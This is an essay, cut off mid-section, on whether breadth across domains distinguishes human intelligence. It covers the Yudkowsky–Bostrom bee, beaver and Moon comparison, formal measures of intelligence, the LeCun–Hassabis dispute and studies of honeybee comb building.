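# Domain generality as the mark of human intelligence: the bee's hive, the beaver's dam and work on the Moon

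## The bee, the beaver and the human: the argument

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither animal does the other's work. A person who watches both can learn both crafts, and can even combine them by building a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used this comparison to argue that breadth sets human intelligence apart, since humans can learn to do many kinds of task well, including kinds their ancestors never met. They also gave the example of work on the Moon, where people have walked although none of their ancestors ever had to cope with a vacuum.

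Yudkowsky and Bostrom were thinking about machines when they wrote this. To them, a program that could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else resembled the bee, and they wanted to say what it lacked. The comparison raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether human intelligence really is broader than that of other animals, what makes it so, and whether "general" is the right word for it. A reader can be sure that it is broader without knowing why.

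Nineteenth-century thinkers debated whether spiders, birds, bees and beavers build by instinct or intelligence, according to an essay in the magazine Cabinet. They thought the answer was relevant to what distinguishes animals from humans. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the narrower question of whether skill at one kind of building helps an animal do another.

### The versions from 2008 to 2025

The oldest of the texts is Yudkowsky's blog post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which the wiki page *General intelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong dates to 28 October 2008. In it, Yudkowsky asks whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, counts as intelligent. In his version of the argument, a human sees how bees and beavers build, then builds a dam with a honeycomb structure "for extra strength".

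*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim than the 2008 post. The post says only that the beaver doesn't build hives, while the chapter says that a beaver "can't learn to build a hive" and calls the human capacity to learn both crafts "a unique ability among biological lifeforms". The chapter replaces the honeycomb dam with two other examples. Humans have left footprints on the Moon, and they do millions of different things to feed themselves, few of which natural selection directly prepared them to do. The draft dates from 2011, and the chapter came out in June 2014.

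They cared about generality because it makes safety harder to ensure. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and prepare for each problem, but nobody can do this for a system that acts in thousands of contexts, including some that no human has encountered. Its designers would have to specify good behaviour in terms of consequences, which the system itself would have to predict.

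The honeycomb dam appears again in Yudkowsky's (2013) technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where "a human engineer" looks over the hive and the dam and then designs the combined structure. The comparison is one of three steps towards his definition of intelligence, which combines breadth across domains with the power to steer events and efficiency in doing so.

Later versions of the argument come from Arbital, a former online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. In *General intelligence*, an Arbital entry now on the LessWrong wiki, the bee is "born with" its ability and the beaver has an instinct for dams, while the human looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with honeycomb reinforcement. The entry also shifts the comparison to chimpanzees, which, by its figures, share 95% of human DNA and have brains a third the size of human brains.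 A shorter Arbital entry, *Artificial General Intelligence*, adds driving and algebra to the things humans manage without having had time to evolve for them.

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the programming library Keras, wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, much as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied in December 2017 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He argued that the human's problem is much more general than the octopus's, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't".

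The most recent restatement is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* replaces the bee and the beaver with a peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface of the sea. It notes that humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed themselves.

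The human's task differs between versions. In 2008 he builds the dam, in 2011 he learns two crafts, in 2013 he designs, and on Arbital he imagines. Imagining a honeycomb dam is much easier than building one that holds back a river. The engineer of 2013 also has years of schooling, which a lone observer of bees does not. This difference matters a great deal to the question of what makes human intelligence broad. None of the versions names anyone who has built such a dam.

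### Domains, transfer and learning

A domain is a class of problems with its own objects and regularities. Comb building is one: its objects are wax and cells, and its regularities concern how thin a wall can be before it fails. Damming a stream with mud and wood is another, and so is walking in the Moon's low gravity. The borders are partly a matter of choice. A beaver that plugs a leak with an unfamiliar material has entered a new domain if each material counts separately, but not if "building with whatever lies to hand" is a single domain. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people pick up whole new domains the way a beaver might learn to chew a different kind of wood. The beaver's adjustment is flexibility within a domain, because the conditions are unusual but the task is the same. The argument still holds if animal builders have plenty of this flexibility, as they may.

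Narrow competence is skill in one domain that does not help its owner learn another. The skill itself can be poor or excellent. Deep Blue was the best chess player in the world but, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, it could not play checkers. A bee may make better comb than any human beginner. Domain generality is the ability to learn and act well in many domains, including ones not encountered during evolution or training. It comes in degrees.

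Inborn behaviour develops without the animal having seen it done or been taught it. A species' ancestral environment is the set of conditions in which natural selection shaped its inherited abilities. The beaver's includes streams and trees, but no animal's includes the vacuum of the Moon. Human work on the Moon therefore supports the argument in a way that human dam-building cannot. A sceptic might attribute dam-building to an inherited ability to pile up sticks and mud, but humans could not have inherited an ability specific to spacesuits.

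Transfer means applying what was learned in one situation to another. Someone who has dammed one stream and moves on to the next relies on near transfer, since the two jobs look alike. Building a honeycomb structure into a dam would be far transfer, because a nursery for larvae and a wall against water share little on the surface. It would also be analogical transfer, which works by matching relations. The builder would reuse the way thin walls brace one another to make a stiff structure from little material, but not the wax. The example therefore requires both the ability to learn in separate domains and the ability to transfer ideas between them, and a person can do the first without the second. Someone might learn to keep bees and to build dams without ever thinking of the bees while building a dam.

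The Arbital entries and the book's website also stress the difference between knowing a lot and being able to learn a lot. Humans can learn to build a moon rocket, but they aren't born knowing how. Their genes could hardly have stored that knowledge, since no ancestor ever worked on one. A test of generality should therefore measure how much a creature learns. Mice learn things such as mazes, but people learn stranger and more complicated things and connect them better.

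*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* illustrates the point with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the way from her house to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been, plan around rush-hour traffic, and lay out the streets of another town. Alice's routes are good enough as long as her errands stay the same, just as the bee's skill is good enough as long as it only has to build hives. But the example doesn't separate having more reusable knowledge from being a better learner. Beth's knowledge is more reusable than Alice's, but she might not master a new subject any faster.

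### Why the general factor is a different subject

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did, and they meant something different by it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) recounts how Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain this. The factor describes that tendency among individuals of one species.

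*General intelligence* gives an example from Spearman's figures. Pupils' marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, while French correlated at 0.88 with a central score drawn from all the tests together. (The entry reads the 0.67 as 67% of the variation in French marks. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the right figure is about 45%.) Suppose that g is all that the two subjects have in common. Then the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with g:

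$$r_{FE} = r_{Fg} \times r_{Eg}, \qquad 0.67 = 0.88 \times r_{Eg}, \qquad r_{Eg} \approx 0.76.$$

Every number here describes a difference between pupils. A capacity that all of them had equally wouldn't contribute to the correlations, because it wouldn't vary, yet it might be what lets a child learn French when a chimpanzee cannot. The bee and beaver argument is about what humans share. The entry makes an analogy with flight. Someone who wants to build the first heavier-than-air machine should ask how birds stay up at all, and would gain little from a "Fly-Q" that ranks individual pigeons by speed and turning radius.

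Yudkowsky also thinks that the differences among people are small. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarizes his view that the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, whether one counts neurons or the evolutionary work behind them. The argument about bees and beavers doesn't depend on this view. It requires only that comparing species is different from ranking the members of one species.

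*General intelligence* treats the general factor as some evidence, because without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ either. But it gives far more weight to the fact that the same species landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem. This is suggestive, but it comes from only one species. Humans differ from chimpanzees in language, in schooling and in the number of people who can pool their work. Because humans have all of these at once, we can't tell from their case alone which was responsible for these achievements.

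### What the authors concede

Bostrom and Yudkowsky hedge the argument more than its short form suggests. They call it "debatable whether human intelligence is truly general", since people are plainly better at some mental tasks than at others, and claim only that it is much more widely applicable than "nonhominid intelligence". Zoologists now count the great apes as hominids, so read strictly, the claim leaves out chimpanzees. Bostrom and Yudkowsky probably meant the older sense of "hominid", which covers humans and their extinct relatives, and the Arbital entries explicitly compare humans with chimpanzees.

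*General intelligence* also concedes that human abilities are uneven. Humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is by any objective measure a much easier problem. They write computer programs badly, and the paper suggests this is partly because they have to use a visual cortex that evolved for other work. Some problems remain out of reach, such as recovering a text from its secure cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint of the text).

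In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky grants that humans "aren't absolutely general" and that they manage on the Moon because it resembles the Earth enough for past experience to remain a guide. An electron, for example, has the same charge in both places. People would fail in a universe where past experience was no guide to the future. Chollet had appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly the result that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in a world as orderly as this one.

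*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify "environments" well enough to make this a formal definition. Yudkowsky made a similar point about intelligence itself in 2013. He argued that early scientists who wondered why fire is hot did better to point at the bright stuff coming off the sticks than to define fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist. He offered his own definition of intelligence as part of his theory, not as part of the question.

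One of these admissions, that generality comes in degrees, is hard to reconcile with the 2011 chapter. If it does come in degrees, some other animals presumably have some of it, and "unique" can only mean that the gap between humans and other animals is very large. This weaker reading is easier to defend but harder to test, because someone has to decide how large the gap must be.

### Six claims

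The example combines at least six claims. Four are about what animals and people do, one is a proposed explanation, and one extends the comparison to machines. Different evidence is relevant to each.

1. The building skills of bees and beavers are inborn and stay within their own domain. Biologists can test this by rearing animals that have never seen a comb or a dam, and by giving builders strange materials or sites. The two halves may well fare differently, since an animal could learn part of its craft from others and still be unable to learn any other craft.

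2. A human can learn both crafts by watching, and can combine them. Experiments on how people carry a solution from one problem to another are the main evidence here. Whether honeycomb would in fact strengthen a dam is a question for engineers.

3. Humans work in places that have no counterpart in the ancestral environment. This one is a matter of historical record. Nobody doubts the footprints, so the useful details are how much the astronauts had to relearn, how long they trained and how much they owed to people and equipment on the ground.

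4. No other species does this. A claim of this form is open to a single counterexample, and the place to look for one is among animals that experimenters have tried to teach unfamiliar tasks. The tasks have to be ones that the animal's body allows. A beaver has no wax glands, so its failure to make comb is no evidence about its mind.

5. One shared capacity explains the breadth. Arbital's wording is looser than it first appears: "some set of factors" in the human brain "seem to sum to a central cognitive capability". Comparisons between humans and other apes bear on this, and so do studies of culture. Chollet argued that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence, which would put much of the capacity outside the individual brain. Yudkowsky replied that genes can rely on anything that is always present, as the visual cortex relies on light, so that a brain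 which needs culture in order to develop may still be the thing that does the work.

6. Machines belong on the same scale. Arbital defines artificial general intelligence as a machine with some form of the property that separates humans from chimpanzees, so that it could learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". Tests of machines on tasks outside their training are the obvious evidence, but there is a prior doubt about whether a single scale exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike any familiar from humans or animals. A machine of that sort might be broader than a beaver and still have no clear place between the beaver and the human. *General intelligence* leaves room for part of this, since it separates generality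 from human-level performance and allows for a mind that is weaker than a human's overall and still highly general.

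## What "general" can mean in theory

Ranking a beaver, a person and a chess program by breadth requires a list of problems to compare them on. The simplest list, which contains every possible problem, is useless for this because any two things compared on it would tie.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997, shows that no search method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Wolpert had already proved a version for learning: under the same assumption, no learning method does better on average than guessing on cases it hasn't yet seen.

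Three points, a, b and c, are enough to show why. There are eight possible functions that assign each point a value of 0 or 1. Two learners see the value at a and then predict the values at b and c. One always predicts the same value as at a, and the other always predicts the opposite value.

| Values at b and c | Number of functions | "Same again" scores | "Opposite" scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal the value at a | 2 | 100% | 0% |
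| One equals it, one differs | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Both differ from it | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all eight | 8 | 50% | 50% |

A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because whatever the learner has seen so far, half of the functions that fit it have a 0 at the next point and half have a 1. Search works the same way. Someone looking for a 1 finds it at the first point they check in four of the eight functions, at the second in two and at the third in one, and the remaining function has no 1. Checking the points in a different order doesn't change these numbers.

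The tie depends on counting all eight functions equally. If only the two constant functions (000 and 111) occur, "same again" scores 100% and "opposite" scores 0%. A milder bias also breaks the tie. If the constant functions make up half of the cases a learner meets and the other six share the rest equally, "same again" is right 67% of the time and "opposite" 33%.

One learner can therefore be better than another only over some class of worlds, or if some worlds count for more than others. Breadth is also relative to a class of worlds, so no learner can be general in the sense of being good at everything.

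Yudkowsky granted this in his 2008 post. He described the human class of worlds as, roughly, fairly simple processes in a lawful universe, which includes far more than the savanna. He added that the great majority of possible universes are featureless disorder in which no mind could achieve anything.

A counting argument supports him. With N points instead of three, there are 2<sup>N</sup> functions, and a table of N bits can specify any of them. But fewer than 2<sup>N−10</sup> descriptions are shorter than N−10 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than its own table. Almost all the problems in the theorem's average are therefore noise. People and bees both fail on them, so these failures are no evidence about which of the two is broader. Which is broader depends on how many regularities each can pick up in the orderly world they share, and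 the theorem does not settle that.

People often use the theorem's name for a different argument. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that a learner with finite energy who spreads it over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument works only if the tasks have little in common. When tasks share something, effort on one helps with others, as learning arithmetic helps with carpentry, navigation and bookkeeping.

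How much a generalist gives up is an empirical question. A 2014 LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, shows how the answer could favour specialists. In its model, a mind's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A balanced mind (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, a partly specialised one (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and a lopsided one (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If all three take the same resources to build, the lopsided mind gives the most power for them. That equality is an assumption, however, and a commenter countered with the fact that people specialised in chemical engineering and programming before evolution could produce a specialist for either.

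### Bits of optimization

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought most of them, including all those from dictionaries and psychologists, assumed a human mind. He wanted a measure that applied equally to a bee, and started with how rare a creature's results are.

List every outcome that the creature might have brought about, and order them by its own preferences. Then find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it got:

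$$\text{optimization power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{fraction of outcomes at least as good}}$$

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, and one in the best millionth scores about 20. Very few of the possible arrangements of sticks and mud in a stream hold back water, so a beaver scores well on dams.

This formula doesn't reward breadth or economy. Yudkowsky added both, including economy so that natural selection wouldn't look as intelligent as human engineers. Natural selection produced the bee and the beaver, so its products cover very different domains, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. Human engineers would do far better with the same time and number of trials. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopts the resulting formula as a rough working definition of intelligence: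 "optimization power divided by resources used".

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division made little sense, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, largely conceded the point. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A random search needs about 2<sup>40</sup> attempts, roughly a trillion, to reach a 40-bit result and about 2<sup>80</sup> to reach an 80-bit one. Doubling the number of random attempts therefore gains only about one bit, while the second mind gets 40 more bits than the first from twice as many calculations. Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with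 the same resources.

A partial ordering leaves many pairs unranked, and the person and the bee may be one of them. If the bee makes better comb than any person can with wax and bare hands, the person isn't better at everything. Calling the person more intelligent overall then means deciding how much comb building counts against everything else. A footnote in the MIRI piece suggests choosing a standard set of environments and goals, weighted towards what people care about. Science would count for more than abstract painting, and the solar system for more than the inside of a black hole. This weighting is sensible if the question is what a machine might do to us, but it biases the measure towards human interests.

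A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found another difficulty. Suppose the task is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is worth fewer bits because many more strings qualify, yet it is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a reader immediately sees the short program that solves it. It would be harder than the song for a searcher who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed.

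Both of them had a point. Bits measure how rare success is, and a simple rule can produce a very rare result. Honeycomb, which repeats one shape, might be an example. If so, a bee could score many bits with a rule that wouldn't help it build anything else.

### A sum over computable environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter put breadth into the formula itself. Their 2007 measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's scores in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

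$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of computable environments, and V is the agent's expected score, from 0 to 1, in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes this as weighting environments by "algorithmic simplicity".

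Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest one and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.25 | 0.2625 |

The generalist wins narrowly. But if we describe the same environments in a language with a shorter word for A, A's K falls from 2 to 1 and its weight rises to 0.5. The specialist then scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.4125, although neither has changed.

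Mathematicians' standard answer to this worry is that K differs by at most a fixed constant between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of a program that translates one into the other. The constant hardly matters for an environment that takes a million bits to describe. But the environments with the shortest descriptions have the heaviest weights in the sum, and there the constant can decide the ranking, as a single bit did in the example. Someone who wanted the bee to rank first could choose a language in which "build comb" is the shortest program.

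Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, on which a creature that fails in most environments still has a score. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as unfeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, which would be a fair complaint if Legg and Hutter had set a pass mark. The no-free-lunch tie also doesn't arise, because the environments don't count equally.

Goldfeder and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they ask how anyone would do the measurement. No algorithm can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Hutter themselves wrote that "various practical challenges" had to be overcome before their definition could become a usable test.

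It isn't clear how well people would do on such a test. According to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, they would do badly, because they would be very poor at predicting a complicated computer program picked at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs. The weights also make these failures matter less, since a program that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of only 2<sup>−1000</sup>, although there are a great many programs of that length.

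### Skill for a given amount of experience

Both of these measures reward performance, however the agent came by it. Chollet objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A designer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building the solution in or by supplying enough training data, and the skill then reveals little about the system's ability to learn. He proposed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form, it is an average over a chosen range of tasks:

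$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average of } \frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two learners each start with 10 bits of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, one after 90 more bits of experience and the other after 40. The totals are 100 and 50, so the second learner scores twice as high. A bee that hatches already able to build comb would score close to zero for that skill, however good the comb, because it has not generalized from experience to anything new. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom praised in the person who watches the bee.

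Chollet also sorted generalization into levels. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, as a spam filter does with new emails. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the designer didn't foresee. His example was a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. A beaver that repairs its dam with unfamiliar material shows local or perhaps broad generalization, depending on how strange the material is. A person who applies the idea of a honeycomb to a dam is attempting extreme generalization.

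Chollet's measure also depends on choosing a class of worlds, because someone has to pick the range of tasks. He picked tasks that matter to humans, and accepted that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. His measure is therefore well suited to comparing a person with a machine built to do human work, but less suited to comparing a person with a beaver, which has no use for most of those tasks.

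### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk wrote "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

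Hassabis accepted the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, and that such a system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can run any program. Hassabis has been less certain whether a Turing machine could do everything a brain does. In a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, he wondered whether creativity, emotion or dreaming might turn out to be special to the human mind.

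LeCun answered in February 2026 in a paper written with Goldfeder and two others. They deny having confused anything. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and take general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say that humans have neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

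Hassabis's claim is too strong if taken literally. Any learner that follows a program can be given a sequence that it always fails to predict, even if it sees all the previous digits before each guess. A second program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the learner and, at each step, writing down a different digit from the one it predicts. The sequence is computable because a program produces it, yet the learner gets every digit wrong, however long it runs and however much memory it has. If the brain is a Turing machine, there are computable patterns it can never learn from data alone.

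A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. Someone who knew the program behind the sequence could teach it to a person, who could then work out the digits with pencil and paper. No one could teach it to a bee. But following instructions step by step is much less than understanding a domain, so this limited kind of generality is weak support for the case.

The reply from finite memory is correct, but it would rule out generality in any physical system. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible pictures made of just 100 black or white dots, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that power. A brain that stores B bits has at most 2<sup>B</sup> states, so it can implement at most 2<sup>B</sup> ways of sorting. To cover them all, it would need about 10<sup>30</sup> bits, far more than any brain or computer can store. Every physical system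 can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. By this standard the bee, the person and the data centre are all specialists, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

LeCun's argument about the eye is more telling. If a surgeon scrambled the fibres that run from the eye to the brain, the brain would still receive the same information, but neighbouring points in the world would end up far apart in the visual cortex. LeCun thinks the brain could never relearn to see, because neurons in that region connect mainly to their neighbours. The order of the inputs wouldn't matter to a fully general learner. LeCun's claim about human wiring could be false, but if it is true, human vision depends on a regularity of the physical world, that nearby things tend to belong together. That fits Yudkowsky's description of the human class of worlds fairly well.

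### Words and facts

Much of the quarrel is about the word "general". Yudkowsky, Chollet and Hassabis are willing to call something general even if it has limits, much as people call a hospital general although it can't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. They expect the objection that this is only semantics, and answer that semantics matters a great deal when a word names the goal of a whole field. Researchers who think that humans are general may set out to copy humans, and so aim too low. One could accept this reason for choosing a different goal for AI research without changing one's mind about what humans can do.

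Hassabis doesn't use "general" consistently either. In December 2025 he used it to mean what an architecture could learn in principle. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that by October 2026 he wanted artificial general intelligence to have the full cognitive range of the human brain and to be capable of original thought. His proposed test was to give a machine only the science known before 1901 and see whether it could arrive at Einstein's 1905 papers. LeCun's complaint that "general" really means "human-level" has some force against this later usage. The test is also an odd measure of breadth, since it requires extraordinary depth in physics and nearly every human would fail it.

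The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. LeCun and his co-authors propose a replacement, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which emphasises how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. This is close to Chollet's measure, and the range of learnable tasks is most of what domain generality means. LeCun's group also says that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

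The paper does make one factual claim that goes against the bee-and-beaver argument, namely that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address and poorly outside it. Yudkowsky could accept this claim if the range includes algebra, engineering and walking on the Moon. If it includes only what mattered for survival in the past, people's success at those things is evidence against the claim. The paper doesn't specify the range, so the claim is hard to test.

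Another disagreement is partly about words and partly about facts. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity on which all systems can in principle be compared, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities tied to particular ways of life. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist sees the ant and the human navigator as solving the same problem by different means, while a pluralist thinks they are solving different problems, and so denies that anyone can add up scores across species as Legg and Hutter do.

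Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts every successful way of life as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The bee-and-beaver comparison doesn't need most of realism, and it doesn't need a total score. A pluralist who refuses to rank the bee against the beaver can still notice that humans, unlike bees and beavers, take up crafts from many ways of life. But the pluralist can fairly question how the domains are counted, because people drew up the list and may have divided their own activities more finely than the beaver's.

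### Whether bad chess matters

Chess is the main example used to argue that humans are specialists. LeCun said of human players, "We suck", because people can't hold enough branching lines of play in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues extend this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. They say he is good by human standards but bad at chess by any objective standard, because an ordinary programmer can now write a program that beats him easily.

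They connect this with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as walking, but do much better at tasks that people find hard, such as chess. The usual explanation is that human movement and perception evolved under natural selection for a very long time, so people don't notice how difficult they are, whereas there was never any selection for playing chess. The paradox is good evidence that how difficult a task feels to people is a poor guide to how difficult it is in itself. It also confirms that human abilities are uneven, which the defenders of human generality had already conceded.

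However, a mind can be better at some tasks than others without being narrow. Yudkowsky and Bostrom compared how many kinds of task different creatures can learn, while the chess example compares how well a person and a machine do at one task. Carlsen's defeats don't count against the argument, because it doesn't claim that people reach the best possible level in every domain. In Legg and Hutter's sum, weak chess gives a person a smaller term, but a bee, which can't learn chess at all, gets zero for it.

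If anything, the paradox supports the other side. If evolution gave people no special equipment for chess, then every child who learns the game is learning something that natural selection never prepared humans to do. Hassabis similarly said that the amazing thing was that humans had invented chess in the first place, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue easily if the rules had let him kick it off the table. Deep Blue had no defence against this because its program represented nothing outside the game.

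Domain generality requires a creature to learn and act *well* in many domains, and chess does show that "well" is ambiguous. If it means close to the best possible performance, people qualify in few domains and may be little broader than beavers. If it means well enough to be useful, or better than any other animal, people qualify in a great many. The bee-and-beaver argument clearly relies on the lower standard, and it is fair to apply the same standard to the animals. A beaver that learned to make crude comb-like walls would count as having entered a new domain, even if a bee would do it far better.

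Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people. This example is more relevant than chess because it concerns a whole domain rather than rank within one. But echolocation depends heavily on ears and voice, and if the beaver's lack of wax glands is no evidence about its mind, people's lack of the right ears and voice is no evidence about theirs. A stronger counterexample would be a task that some animal can learn but that people with suitable instruments can't learn even badly.

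## Studies of how bees build comb and beavers build dams

Rearing experiments can show whether bees and beavers are born with their building skills, and experiments with unfamiliar materials or sites can show how flexible those skills are. Neither tests whether the animal could learn a different craft, so even complete results would not settle whether the skills are confined to one domain.

Building is much easier to study in bees than in beavers. Bees build quickly and in boxes, where a researcher can photograph their wax every few hours or replace part of it with plastic. Most of the measurements therefore come from bees.

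### From flakes of wax to hexagons

Worker bees secrete wax as small flakes from glands in the abdomen, then chew and moisten it until it is soft enough to shape. To make one pound of wax, bees have to eat about eight pounds of honey, according to *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes* (Gharooni-Fard, Kavaraganahalli Prasanna and colleagues, 2025).

The Swiznaturalist François Huber described how honeybees build comb more than two centuries ago, and *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (Gallo and Chittka, 2018) summarizes his account. A single worker starts the comb at the top of the hive. Others add balls of wax to form a block, carve the bases of the cells out of it, and then build up the walls with more wax. The first row has a different shape from the rest because everything below hangs from it. Workers don't keep to their own cells. They carry on wherever others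 have left off, shave away surplus wax, and correct each other's mistakes. Huber once saw one bee put down wax out of line and another move it to a better place.

Finished comb has cells on both sides, and neighbouring cells share their walls. The two sides are offset by half a cell, so the middle of each cell lies opposite a point where three cells on the other side meet. The base of each cell is a shallow pyramid with three diamond-shaped faces, and the cell shares each face with one of those three cells.

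A bee doesn't need to know the overall pattern to place a new cell correctly. In *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees*, Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023) gave bees sheets of wax with shallow dents and bumps. The bees lined up their new cells with the dents, which resemble the clefts between half-built cells at the edge of a comb. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which the state of the work prompts the next step and no one needs to direct the builders.

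### Warm wax or the bees' own shaping

New cells are roughly round, and their walls straighten as the work goes on. In 2004, Pirk and colleagues proposed that bees build cylinders, and that the wax then warms and softens, letting surface tension pull the shared walls flat, as happens between soap bubbles. Karihaloo and colleagues supported a version of this idea in 2013. Bauer and Bienefeld argued against it the same year, because they had measured the wax with thermal cameras and found that it never became hot enough to reshape itself.

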